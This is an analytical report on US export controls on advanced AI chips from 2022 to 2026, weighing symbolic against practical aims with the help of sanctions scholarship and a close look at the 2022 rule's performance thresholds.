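# Symbolic and Practical Aims in US Export Controls on AI Chips

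## AI chips, export controls and the dispute over their purpose

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines and software used to make them. The Biden administration started the policy, and the second Trump administration has tightened it in some places and loosened it in others. Officials have given fairly consistent reasons for the controls. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists the stated aims as restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, slowing its development of competitive AI, and sustaining the American lead. Military use is among the main concerns. People disagree about whether the controls achieve these aims, and about whether some measures served mainly to show resolve to Beijing, Congress or voters.

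### What an AI chip does and who can make one

Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that an AI chip, unlike a computer's ordinary processor, performs a massive number of calculations at the same time.

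A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this across trillions of words. Producing an answer with the finished model takes far less computation than training it, but each new word requires another pass through the weights, and a popular service does this for millions of people. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them and split the work. The combined processing power is usually called "compute".

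*Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the thinking behind the 2022 rules as a simple equation in which performance equals the quality of the chips times their quantity. A country with worse chips can therefore make up some of the difference by using more of them. If each chip has a fifth of the power, five times as many will match the total on paper, though the larger cluster uses more electricity and loses more time passing data around. CSIS counts the failure to allow for this substitution among the oversights of the first rules. Memory also matters, because even a fast chip sits idle while it waits for data. AI chips therefore rely on high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place close to the processor.

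Very few companies can design advanced AI chips, manufacture them, or supply the machines and memory they require. Nvidia, in California, is the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States shared the entire market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023, according to CSIS. Each of these companies built its position over decades and at enormous expense.

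The key suppliers are all based in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Otherwise the controls would be close to pointless, because China could buy elsewhere. But because some of these suppliers are abroad, the US government cannot act entirely alone, and it has had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan over matching restrictions on chipmaking machines.

### How an export control works

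An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed good or technology abroad without a government licence. The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President authority over "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the goods it controls, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and the destination. For chips, the list sets performance thresholds above which the exporter has to apply for a licence.

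Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it; some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under *case-by-case review*, officials have no default answer and weigh each application on its facts and any conditions the rule sets. A government can therefore open a market without taking anything off the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but changed the review policy for sales to China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more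 likely to apply when refusal is not presumed.

Controls can also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy, and exporters need licences for a wider range of goods when selling to them. For advanced chips, the location of the buyer's headquarters also matters, so selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore requires a licence, just as selling to its parent does.

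The rules also apply to goods made outside the United States. A typical Nvidia chip is made in Taiwan and may reach a customer in Asia without ever entering the United States, but American law still covers it in two ways. First, a foreign-made item falls under the controls if it contains more than a minimal amount of American-sourced material. Second, the *foreign direct product rule* covers goods that a foreign factory makes using American technology, software or equipment. BIS expanded that rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and has widened it since. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American tools, so few advanced chips fall outside the rule.

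For years, though, the rules dealt with the movement of chips. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing any. This is called remote access, and no general BIS control on it took effect until November 2026.

### Who decides

On paper, several agencies share responsibility for US export controls. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* directs the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, with other agencies as appropriate. Defense, Energy and State each make their own recommendation on a company's licence application, according to *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, in which the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises a GAO study. If they disagree, the application goes to the Operating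 Committee, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes in *Operating Committee (OC)*. The committee's chair decides, and an agency that objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee.

That procedure handles individual licences. The large decisions have come from higher up, and quickly, since the 2018 Act lets BIS issue rules without first inviting public comment. President Trump announced the H200 sales himself, in December 2025, a month before BIS published the rule. In November 2026 the bureau went out of its way to disclaim authorship of its own regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI.)

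Commerce, the Treasury, the White House and Congress can back the same rule for different reasons, so "the government's motive" for a measure may be several motives.

### The measures, 2022 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service dates the measures up to September 2025; the later ones appear in BIS's own rules and announcements.

| Date | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines going to China | Tighter |
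| October 2023 | Revised thresholds, to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines; 140 additions to the Entity List | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries | Tighter on paper; never enforced |
| April and July 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China (April); reversal (July), with 15% of proceeds to go to the US government under terms reported in August | Tighter, then looser |
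| December 2025 and January 2026 | Announcement of H200 sales to China in return for a 25% payment (December); case-by-case review (January) | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies; licences for five more countries; formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". This is a fair description of the period as a whole, but it fits 2025 poorly. That year the government dropped a worldwide system of controls, banned a chip, lifted the ban, and then agreed to allow sales of a much better chip.

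### Three positions

Defenders of the controls accept the stated purpose and think the policy works. CSIS reads the 2022 rules as an attempt to degrade China's AI capabilities over time rather than halt its progress at once. On this view, a good Chinese model in the second or third year is weak evidence against the controls, since its developers may have trained it on chips they bought before the rules covered them. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the position hard to refute early on. Assessments of the relaxation of the controls offer better support for the policy. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up a shortfall of compute for training. If there was a shortfall, the controls were probably having some effect, although a chip shortage does not necessarily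 slow AI development.

Others accept the purpose of the controls but argue that they fail to achieve it. Some think the controls are too easy to get around and want tighter rules. CSIS cites investigative reports of smuggling, with some bulk orders above $100 million, and many members of Congress complain of loopholes, especially remote access. Others think the controls backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry, and would rather sell advanced chips so that Chinese companies keep depending on American suppliers. But China adopted a national plan to lead the world in chips by 2030 in 2014, well before the controls, so this second group has to show that the controls sped up an effort already under way.

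A third camp doubts the purpose itself, and holds that the controls serve largely to show toughness or to bargain. Its members can point to the timing of the November 2026 rule, which makes it look like a show of toughness. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia later reinstated him. But scandals also expose real gaps, and officials who sincerely wanted to close one might act just as quickly.

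The evidence for bargaining is more direct. In July 2025 BIS lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS also reportedly held back other controls during tariff talks. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on that same company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report.

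Showing toughness and bargaining are different kinds of aim, though they are usually mentioned together. A measure has a *symbolic aim* when it is meant to convey a message, whatever it does to the target's capabilities. It has a *practical aim* when it is meant to change what the target can do or chooses to do. Bargaining is a practical aim because someone who offers to lift a control in exchange for magnets is trying to change Chinese policy, and the offer has value only if the control harms China. A control that did no harm could still impress voters. Evidence that officials traded controls away therefore counts against the view that the policy was pure denial, intended only to keep a capability from a rival, but it does not show that the controls were symbolic.

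### What a measure was for and what it did

The purpose of the controls is a separate question from their effect, though people often combine the two by asking whether the controls are a signal or produce outcomes. A rule that officials adopt for show can still cut off a great many chips, because exporters have to obey it whatever the motive. A rule they intend to work can fail because of bad drafting, smuggling or a change of government.

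BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, to curb China's access to chips and compute through third countries. The Biden administration left office five days later, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Its restrictions on those countries therefore had almost no chance to work, and nobody could infer from this whether the people who drafted the rule were sincere or only posing.

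The questions of motive and effect also need different evidence. Evidence of motive includes a measure's wording, its timing, who asked for it, what officials said and what drawbacks they accepted. Judging effect requires comparing China's actual progress with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence overlaps in one case. If officials know that a measure has a loophole, have the means to close it and leave it open for years, that failure is some evidence about their motive. Even then, there are possible innocent explanations, such as a weak legal basis or a shortage of staff.

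Tang and Tran argue that Washington has never settled whether the controls are meant to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. This also makes it harder to say whether the controls work. Suppose China's best models trail America's by a year and its companies train them on licensed Nvidia chips. An official who wanted a cap would call that a failure, while one who wanted China to keep relying on American hardware could call it a success.

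## How sanctions research separates symbolic from practical aims

Political scientists argued about symbolic and practical aims long before the United States restricted AI chips. They mostly discussed economic sanctions, a term that Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999), uses for any trade or financial policy that a government adopts to influence another country. Governments kept imposing sanctions even though scholars kept finding that they failed. According to a Cato Institute policy analysis (1985), Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott studied 103 episodes since the First World War and found that the share with any success fell from almost half to about a quarter after 1973. A later Cato Institute paper concluded that the chief purpose of sanctions is to send signals.

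Critics of the chip controls sometimes likewise infer a symbolic motive from poor results. The sanctions literature is useful largely because it explains why that inference is flawed and what would count as evidence of motive.

Sanctions research fits the chip controls imperfectly. In *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, Nossal (1989) reserves the word "sanction" for a penalty on an act that the sender considers wrong. The chip controls do not penalize any one Chinese act, so nobody can judge them by whether China stopped an offending act.

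### Lindsay's five aims

In 1986 the political scientist James Lindsay sorted the aims of sanctions into five kinds, which Nossal lists. The examples below come from *DDI Analysis of Economic Sanctions* (1982), a once-secret CIA study of 13 cases.

| Aim | What the sender wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The target changes its policy | In 1971 French companies stopped taking Algerian oil, to win better terms after Algeria nationalised French holdings |
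| Subversion | The target's government falls | The United States first imposed sanctions on Cuba in the hope of removing Fidel Castro |
| Deterrence | The target, or others, refrain from similar acts later | The United States cut off aid and nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in the late 1970s, partly as a warning to other states that might seek nuclear weapons |
| International symbolism | Foreign governments receive a message | In 1982 the European Community banned Argentine imports for 30 days after the invasion of the Falklands, but exempted contracts that companies had already signed |
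| Domestic symbolism | The public at home sees its government act | After Iran seized American hostages, sanctions met the need to "do something" quickly |

Compliance and subversion are plainly practical aims. Deterrence is harder to classify because the sender tries to change later behaviour by sending a message. This report treats it as practical because deterrence fails if it changes nobody's choices, whereas a government that only wants to register disapproval succeeds by expressing it.

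Sanctions rarely have only one kind of aim. Britain said that it imposed sanctions on Rhodesia to end a rebellion by the white minority government. According to the CIA study, Prime Minister Harold Wilson also wanted to unseat the Rhodesian leader, keep other countries from using force and protect Britain's reputation. Aims also change over time. When Castro stayed in power, American officials turned to raising the economic cost of the Cuban-Soviet alliance for both countries.

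Nossal thinks the list leaves out retribution, the wish to hurt a wrongdoer for what he did. Retribution succeeds as soon as the target suffers any harm, which may explain why politicians like sanctions more than scholars do. It also means that a measure's results can't disprove the claim that its motive was retribution.

### Baldwin's reply to the critics

Baldwin objects that critics study whether sanctions work, while officials have to decide whether to use them. That decision depends on the alternatives. If sanctions have a one-in-ten chance of success and every other option has a one-in-twenty chance, a government may sensibly choose sanctions even though they will usually fail. War might work better, but few would accept the losses. Baldwin compares choosing sanctions to buying a Chevrolet because a Mercedes costs too much, which nobody would call a "merely symbolic" purchase.

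Doing nothing is also an alternative, and it has consequences. When a government declines to restrict trade, the trade goes ahead, and other countries draw conclusions from that. Lindsay argued that if Britain had imposed no sanctions on Rhodesia, most countries would have thought Britain approved of the regime. A decision should therefore be compared with what would have followed from another choice, not with how things stood on the day it was made.

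Baldwin also argues that a measure should be judged by all its aims and costs. He considers how far it achieved its goals, what it cost the sender and the target, and how much each had at stake, since a target with more to lose is harder to move. The cost to the target counts even when the target does not give in. Baldwin borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man buys a bullet and his enemy buys a bulletproof vest. Whether the bullet was a waste or a fine investment depends on how expensive the vest was. By the same reasoning, a chip control that smugglers get around has still had an effect if the buyer pays far more for the chip.

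Baldwin rejects the contrast many writers draw between sanctions that serve foreign policy and sanctions that "only" send a message. He argues that a government trying to change what other governments think is trying to influence them, just as it would be if it fired a shot across a ship's bow. He is right about messages to foreigners. An international signal can be serious statecraft, and calling a measure symbolic describes how it is supposed to work without implying that it is frivolous. His argument is weaker for domestic signals, which are meant to change the minds of the government's own voters.

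An analyst who can add aims freely will nearly always find one that the measure achieved. Nossal warns that a clever enough reconstruction may read more into a decision than its makers had in mind. Governments also have reasons to keep their aims vague. According to the CIA study, one advantage of unstated objectives is that the public has no basis for judging success or failure. Baldwin's rule is that scholars should judge a policy by its makers' real goals and ignore any they announced because they were easy to reach. The rule is sound, but applying it requires some way of finding out what the real goals were.

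### Denial and coercion

Most of this literature is about coercion, in which the sender makes life worse for the target until the target changes its policy. A government that practises denial withholds something the target needs without demanding a change in policy, so the target can remain defiant. Nossal draws a similar distinction in criminal punishment. The prospect of prison may deter a burglar, but a burglar who is already in prison cannot break into houses even if he wants to, so it makes little sense to say that he has been deterred.

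Coercion therefore succeeds if the target changes course at least partly because of the pressure, whereas denial succeeds if the target can do less than it could have done without the control. Defiance is not evidence that denial has failed, and a delay counts as an achievement if the time matters.

American policy towards Pakistan shows how much the two verdicts can differ. The United States banned nuclear transfers, cut off aid and lobbied other suppliers to do the same. Pakistan kept its weapons programme, so the policy failed as coercion. But the CIA found that the policy had made Pakistan depend on a clandestine procurement network and slowed the programme.

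Denial also has to last, whereas a sender lifts a coercive sanction in exchange for concessions. If a government lifts a denial measure, the target can start catching up at once, whatever it promised in return. But the longer the measure lasts, the more time the target has to find substitutes. Rhodesia became much more self-reliant in manufactured goods under sanctions, and the CIA analysts thought the sanctions had left the country, by then Zimbabwe, with a stronger economy than it would otherwise have had.

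States have a particular reason to prefer denial when they sanction rivals. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* explains that adversaries expect to clash again, so they often accept economic losses rather than make concessions that would strengthen the other side in the next dispute. It counts China among the countries against which American economic coercion has generally failed. An official who expects no concession from Beijing can still believe that denial will work, since it does not require one.

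### Why a free gesture tells a rival little

A government that wants to show resolve may not be believed, because a bluffing government would say the same things. The standard solution is a costly signal. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a bluffing government and 30 to a serious one. If sending the signal requires no sacrifice, both will send it and the rival will learn nothing. If it means giving up something worth 20, only the serious government will send it, so the rival can tell the two apart.

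Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. He can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. He can also *tie hands* by making a public threat or commitment, which exposes him to punishment from voters only if he backs down. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that real leaders do sometimes bluff and leaves the reason as a puzzle.

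Later work has complicated both ideas. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) casts doubt on whether tying hands works as the theory claims. It argues that voters care about national honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat, and that authoritarian governments do not see a democracy's domestic politics the way the theory assumes. If so, a president who publicly vows not to loosen chip controls tells Beijing less than Fearon's model suggests.

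*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two types of cost. *Instalment costs* fall due over time, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are those the sender has already incurred but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, high-cost signals were more credible than free ones under all four mechanisms. Low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, except where the costs were reducible, so a rival may ignore a low-cost gesture as well as a free one.

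An export control is mostly an instalment signal, because the country gives up sales for as long as the control is in force. Its resolve is only as believable as its willingness to keep giving up those sales. Quek notes that instalment costs create a commitment problem, because the sender can stop incurring them, as the United States did when it ended the ban on Nvidia's H20. The losses also fall on Nvidia's shareholders, while the officials who wrote the rule lose nothing directly unless the company can cause them political problems in Washington.

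### The grain embargo of 1980

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Jimmy Carter responded in January with sanctions, the largest of which was a partial grain embargo. Baldwin points out that the United States had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons in 1980, so doing nothing would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record. Carter let through the 8 million tons that a long-term agreement guaranteed and withheld the other 17 million.

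As a practical measure, the embargo had a modest effect for one year. Its official aim was a Soviet withdrawal, which did not happen. According to the CIA, most of the governments involved were convinced from the start that only force could achieve that. A narrower practical aim was to disrupt Soviet plans for improving people's diets. The United States asked other exporters not to fill the gap, but Argentina refused, and the Soviet Union replaced 9 million of the 17 million tons by the end of September. It imported about a quarter less grain in the agreement year than it had expected. The next year it bought nearly all the grain its ports could handle, and the American share of its imports fell from almost two-thirds to a quarter.

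The same package also stopped sales of superphosphoric acid, a much less famous measure that was more effective at denying supplies to the Soviet Union. Grain had many sellers, but the United States was the only large supplier of the acid, which the Soviet Union needed for fertiliser plants it had bought from France. The cutoff set the Soviet fertiliser programme back by more than a year.

The embargo looks better at first as a signal. Baldwin argues that it made Carter's concern more credible than a diplomatic protest would have, because it cost something. American farmers lost perhaps $1.3 billion in grain and soybean sales. Nossal quotes one official after another saying that the Soviets must "pay" for the invasion, and Carter also presented the sanctions in several speeches as a warning against further aggression. By mid-January, however, Carter could give a stronger warning by threatening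 to meet any Soviet move on the Persian Gulf with force. Nossal also mentions a domestic audience, since 1980 was an election year, but a president who cared only about votes would have had reason to choose a measure that did not hurt farmers.

Ronald Reagan's administration reversed the signal by lifting the embargo in spring 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. The farmers' losses that had made the signal credible in 1980 also made it impossible to sustain, because the political damage at home outweighed the embargo's effect on the Soviet Union. The European Community dropped its own restrictions on grain, and Japan began to argue that it was now freer to sell high technology.

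The two readings share nearly all their facts. A bigger shortfall would have made the embargo both a better denial measure and a more impressive signal, so the tonnage doesn't show which Carter intended. Officials' actions are better evidence. They tried to recruit the other exporters, which they would hardly have needed to do if a gesture was enough, but they went ahead even after Argentina refused. They most likely wanted to hurt the Soviet Union and be seen doing it, and had little hope of changing its policy.

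### Whether sanctions win votes

For a purely domestic signal, the sender does not need the target to suffer or even to notice. Whang (2011), in *Playing to the Home Crowd?*, writes the leader's calculation as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, the value of imposing sanctions is

U = P × B − (1 − P) × C + A − K

where P is the chance that they succeed, B the benefit if they do, C the cost of failing, A the approval the leader gains merely by acting, and K the cost of the sanctions themselves. If there is no chance of success, P is zero, and sanctions are still worthwhile as long as A is at least as large as C and K together. A leader could therefore impose sanctions that he fully expects to fail. Everything depends on whether A exists.

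Whang tested whether sanctions raise presidential approval by comparing 624 months of ratings from the polling firm Gallup, from 1948 to 1999, with the dates on which the United States imposed sanctions. Because approval may also influence the decision to impose sanctions, Whang used two models. One assumes that presidents consider their recent ratings when deciding, and it estimates that approval rose by 1.2 percentage points in the month after sanctions. The other assumes that presidents act on the ratings they expect, and it estimates a gain of 3.3 points. Both results are statistically significant, but approval typically moves by about four points from one month to the next, so a president would have trouble noticing a gain of 1.2.

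Webb (2018), in *Power Politics or Public Pandering?*, found instead that sanctions moderately lowered presidents' approval. The study used a Bayesian time-series model, which tracks how several series affect one another over time, and tested rival assumptions about how the public reacts. *Using economic sanctions does not boost a president's approval rating, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) reports that the data cover sanctions from 1978 to 2005. In that article, Webb suggests that people mind the economic harm at home, but that the loss of approval is too small to stop a president from imposing sanctions he thinks necessary.

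Walentek's *Coercion and Democracy* (2022) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after an event with the change over the same period where the event did not happen. Presidential approval did not rise after sanctions, and it did not fall when presidents failed to carry out a threat. Yet presidents were more likely to carry out their threats after a period of falling approval. Walentek concludes that presidents do play to the home crowd, "but the crowd is indifferent." A revision, *Experience Open to Interpretation* (2024), uses an event study instead and again finds lower approval before sanctions. It proposes that leaders may misread the evidence about how popular sanctions are.

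Jentleson, in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* (2000), called the sanctions literature "among the most contentious and inconclusive in international relations", and studies of how sanctions affect presidential approval also disagree. These studies cover different years and rest on different assumptions, and the average effect is probably small, whether positive or negative. Whang and Walentek roughly agree that presidents tend to turn to sanctions when their ratings are poor, which is more relevant to judging motive. A president who believes that sanctions are popular has a domestic motive for using them even if he is wrong. But the pattern could also arise because a foreign crisis can both damage a president's ratings and call for sanctions.

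These findings apply only partly to chips, because few voters follow changes to performance thresholds. The domestic audience for a chip rule is more likely to be industry or Congress, whose members gain from being seen to take a position. *Sanctioning South Africa*, a study of American, European and Japanese measures against apartheid, treats the design of sanctions as the outcome of competition between interest groups, which approval ratings would not measure. Some of these groups wanted to express disapproval, while others wanted protection from imports.

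### Six tests of motive

Evidence about motive is useful only if governments with different aims would behave differently. Six kinds of evidence meet that condition, but none is conclusive, because in each case something other than a symbolic aim could make a practical measure look symbolic.

*Stated purpose* is the easiest to check and to fake. If officials name a capability they want to limit and explain how the measure will limit it, their claim can at least be proved wrong. If they talk only of standing firm, a symbolic aim is more likely. But vague language can also hide a practical aim. Politicians sometimes understate their goals so they can claim success later, and a government may keep a demand private so the target can give way without humiliation.

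A better guide is whether a measure's design fits its purpose. According to the CIA study, a government needs to work out how a measure will affect the target's economy if it wants to change the target's conduct, but not if it only wants to show disapproval. Researchers can therefore check whether officials chose goods that the target needs and cannot easily buy elsewhere, and whether they dealt with obvious substitutes. When a measure with a practical aim is badly designed, the usual explanation is compromise. The League of Nations left oil out of its sanctions on Italy in 1935, and its members could not agree on what the sanctions were for. Officials can also misjudge a technology, as they did when they set the 2022 chip thresholds.

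*Enforcement effort* means inspectors, investigations, penalties and pressure on the countries that banned goods pass through. A government can announce a ban without spending anything, but enforcement takes money and annoys people, and the public seldom notices it. Enforcement is therefore fairly strong evidence of a practical aim. A lack of enforcement is weaker evidence of a symbolic aim, because an agency may lack staff or legal powers. During the hostage crisis, the United States had full authority over its own companies and every reason to use it, but some of them still traded with Iran. The measure should therefore be effort relative to resources, rather than the number of goods that got through.

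The *timing* of a measure can suggest its aim. A rule that comes soon after a technical development in the target country, or after news of a leak, has a practical explanation. One that comes just before an election or a summit, or during a scandal, raises the suspicion that its aim is symbolic. But political events also allow officials to adopt measures they have wanted for years, so it helps to know when drafting began. If officials had already been working on a rule for a year when a scandal broke, the scandal may explain only the date of publication.

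The fifth test, *willingness to bear costs*, comes from the theory of costly signals. A government that accepts large losses is probably not just performing for voters, but it might be either pursuing denial or sending a serious signal to a rival, and costs alone cannot show which. Low costs are also ambiguous, because a well-targeted measure may cost little. The embargo on superphosphoric acid, for example, was far narrower than the one on grain and delayed its target for longer. Analysts also have to ask whether the people who made the decision bore any of the costs themselves.

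The last test is the *response to evidence of failure*. It may be the most revealing, because it shows what officials do after the announcement has served its purpose. Officials who wanted a practical effect should repair, replace or drop a measure that isn't working, while those who wanted to send a message can leave it alone. But officials with practical aims may also leave a failing measure in place. The CIA analysts warn that a government looks as though it has failed if it eases sanctions without a concession, so officials may keep a disappointing measure to avoid sending the wrong signal. They may also have nothing better to replace it with. Nor does a quick repair prove a practical aim, since officials can make one for show.

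Most measures have several aims, so the tests are better at showing which aim carried more weight than at classifying measures as either symbolic or practical. They are most persuasive when they agree. If a government says little about the target's capabilities, exempts the goods that matter, assigns nobody to enforcement and ignores leaks, a mainly symbolic aim is more likely than a separate innocent explanation for each.

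The list deliberately omits failure, because failure does not prove that a measure was symbolic. Sincere policies also fail, because the target tries to defeat them and officials may misjudge the target, as the United States did when it underestimated how much hardship Iran's revolutionaries would accept.

A sanction's success also doesn't prove that its aim was practical. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda, whose ruler, Idi Amin, was responsible for years of killings. The CIA study describes the embargo as a symbol of disapproval with little economic impact, though it also mentions an unstated hope of undermining Amin. Uganda soon found other buyers for its exports, but Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, took the embargo to mean that the world would not object if he removed Amin by force, and he invaded.

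## The October 2022 chip controls and their 2023 revision

The 2022 chip controls make a good first case for these tests because several officials who designed them have since explained their aims. BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022. A year later, it rewrote the part about AI chips after Nvidia had found a legal way around it.

### The stated purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule mainly on military grounds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that China was also using AI to monitor its own citizens. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for these purposes.

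Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), a speech to a technology conference, he said the United States used to work on a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He no longer thought this was enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He mentioned scientific discovery and economic growth as well as military modernisation. When a commenter later cited Sullivan's words, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the controls were consistent with his policy, then returned immediately to national security and human rights.

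A government that cared only about military use might still conclude that it had to stop sales to everyone in China. China pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of giving its armed forces access to the best commercial technology, and BIS argued that this made it harder for exporters to tell which goods would end up in military use. Earlier, narrower restrictions had also failed. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's military supercomputer centres in 2015, but shell companies bought the chips instead, and the National University of Defense Technology went on using them to build world-leading supercomputers. The 2022 ban covered even American companies that ran data centres in China.

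In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, finds this argument weak. Triolo points out that every military draws on civilian technology, and sees no evidence that any has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. That is a fair objection to claims of an immediate threat, but officials who waited for such evidence would be restricting the chips after the models existed. A commenter on the rule objected more specifically that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, depended on advanced chips.

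### Who wanted what

The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, about the controls. It traces the policy to a small group of analysts who had been looking for ways to secure American dominance in AI before they joined the government. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan came from a Georgetown University think tank, and Chris McGuire from a commission Congress had set up to study AI and national security. McGuire recalls the group realising that "we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain". By 2021 all three were working for Biden, and Chhabra became one of the main architects of the rule.

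These analysts and Sullivan supported the broad aim. Biden seems to have leaned toward both the broad aim and a narrow one. He told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the controls, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

The Commerce Department preferred a looser limit, at least by 2023. Led by Secretary Gina Raimondo, it proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip about as good as the one the company had designed to get around the 2022 rule. The other three agencies and the White House refused. Raimondo later voiced doubts about trying to hold China back at all, but she had supported tightening the controls by extending them to more countries.

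Sullivan has since qualified his own phrase. In Schneider's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview given after he left office, Sullivan says the administration did not want a "total technology blockade" and tried to separate uses that mattered for national security from ordinary commercial ones. He was defending his record, but the administration's efforts to spare consumer chips partly support his account.

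Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, thinks the military rationale is a "nice lie" and that the real aim is economic competition. He argues that China's armed forces will get the AI they want whether or not Chinese companies can buy a particular chip. Ball did not work on the 2022 rule, so he is judging it as an outsider. Even if he is right, the aim was still practical, because the economic aim is a form of denial like the military one, only covering more of China's AI. If officials wanted to hold back Chinese companies but talked only about missiles, they would have misled the public about the rule's purpose while still intending it to work.

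### How the thresholds worked

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second.

An exporter calculates the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so without this adjustment a chip could look twice as powerful merely because it was working at half the precision. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, scores 4,800 either way.

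BIS later named this score "total processing performance", or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write it as

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. The 2 is there because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800.

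The link test was sensible because the chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly, whereas a chip in a games console can be very powerful but works alone. CSIS took the test as an attempt to limit the controls to data-centre chips. But the rule covered only chips that met both the processing-power and link-speed conditions, so a designer could avoid it by slowing the links, which was a much smaller sacrifice than reducing processing power.

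Nvidia's A100, one of its two flagship AI chips, met both conditions. For the Chinese market, Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second and called this version the A800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the A100. It made the H800 from the more powerful H100 in much the same way.

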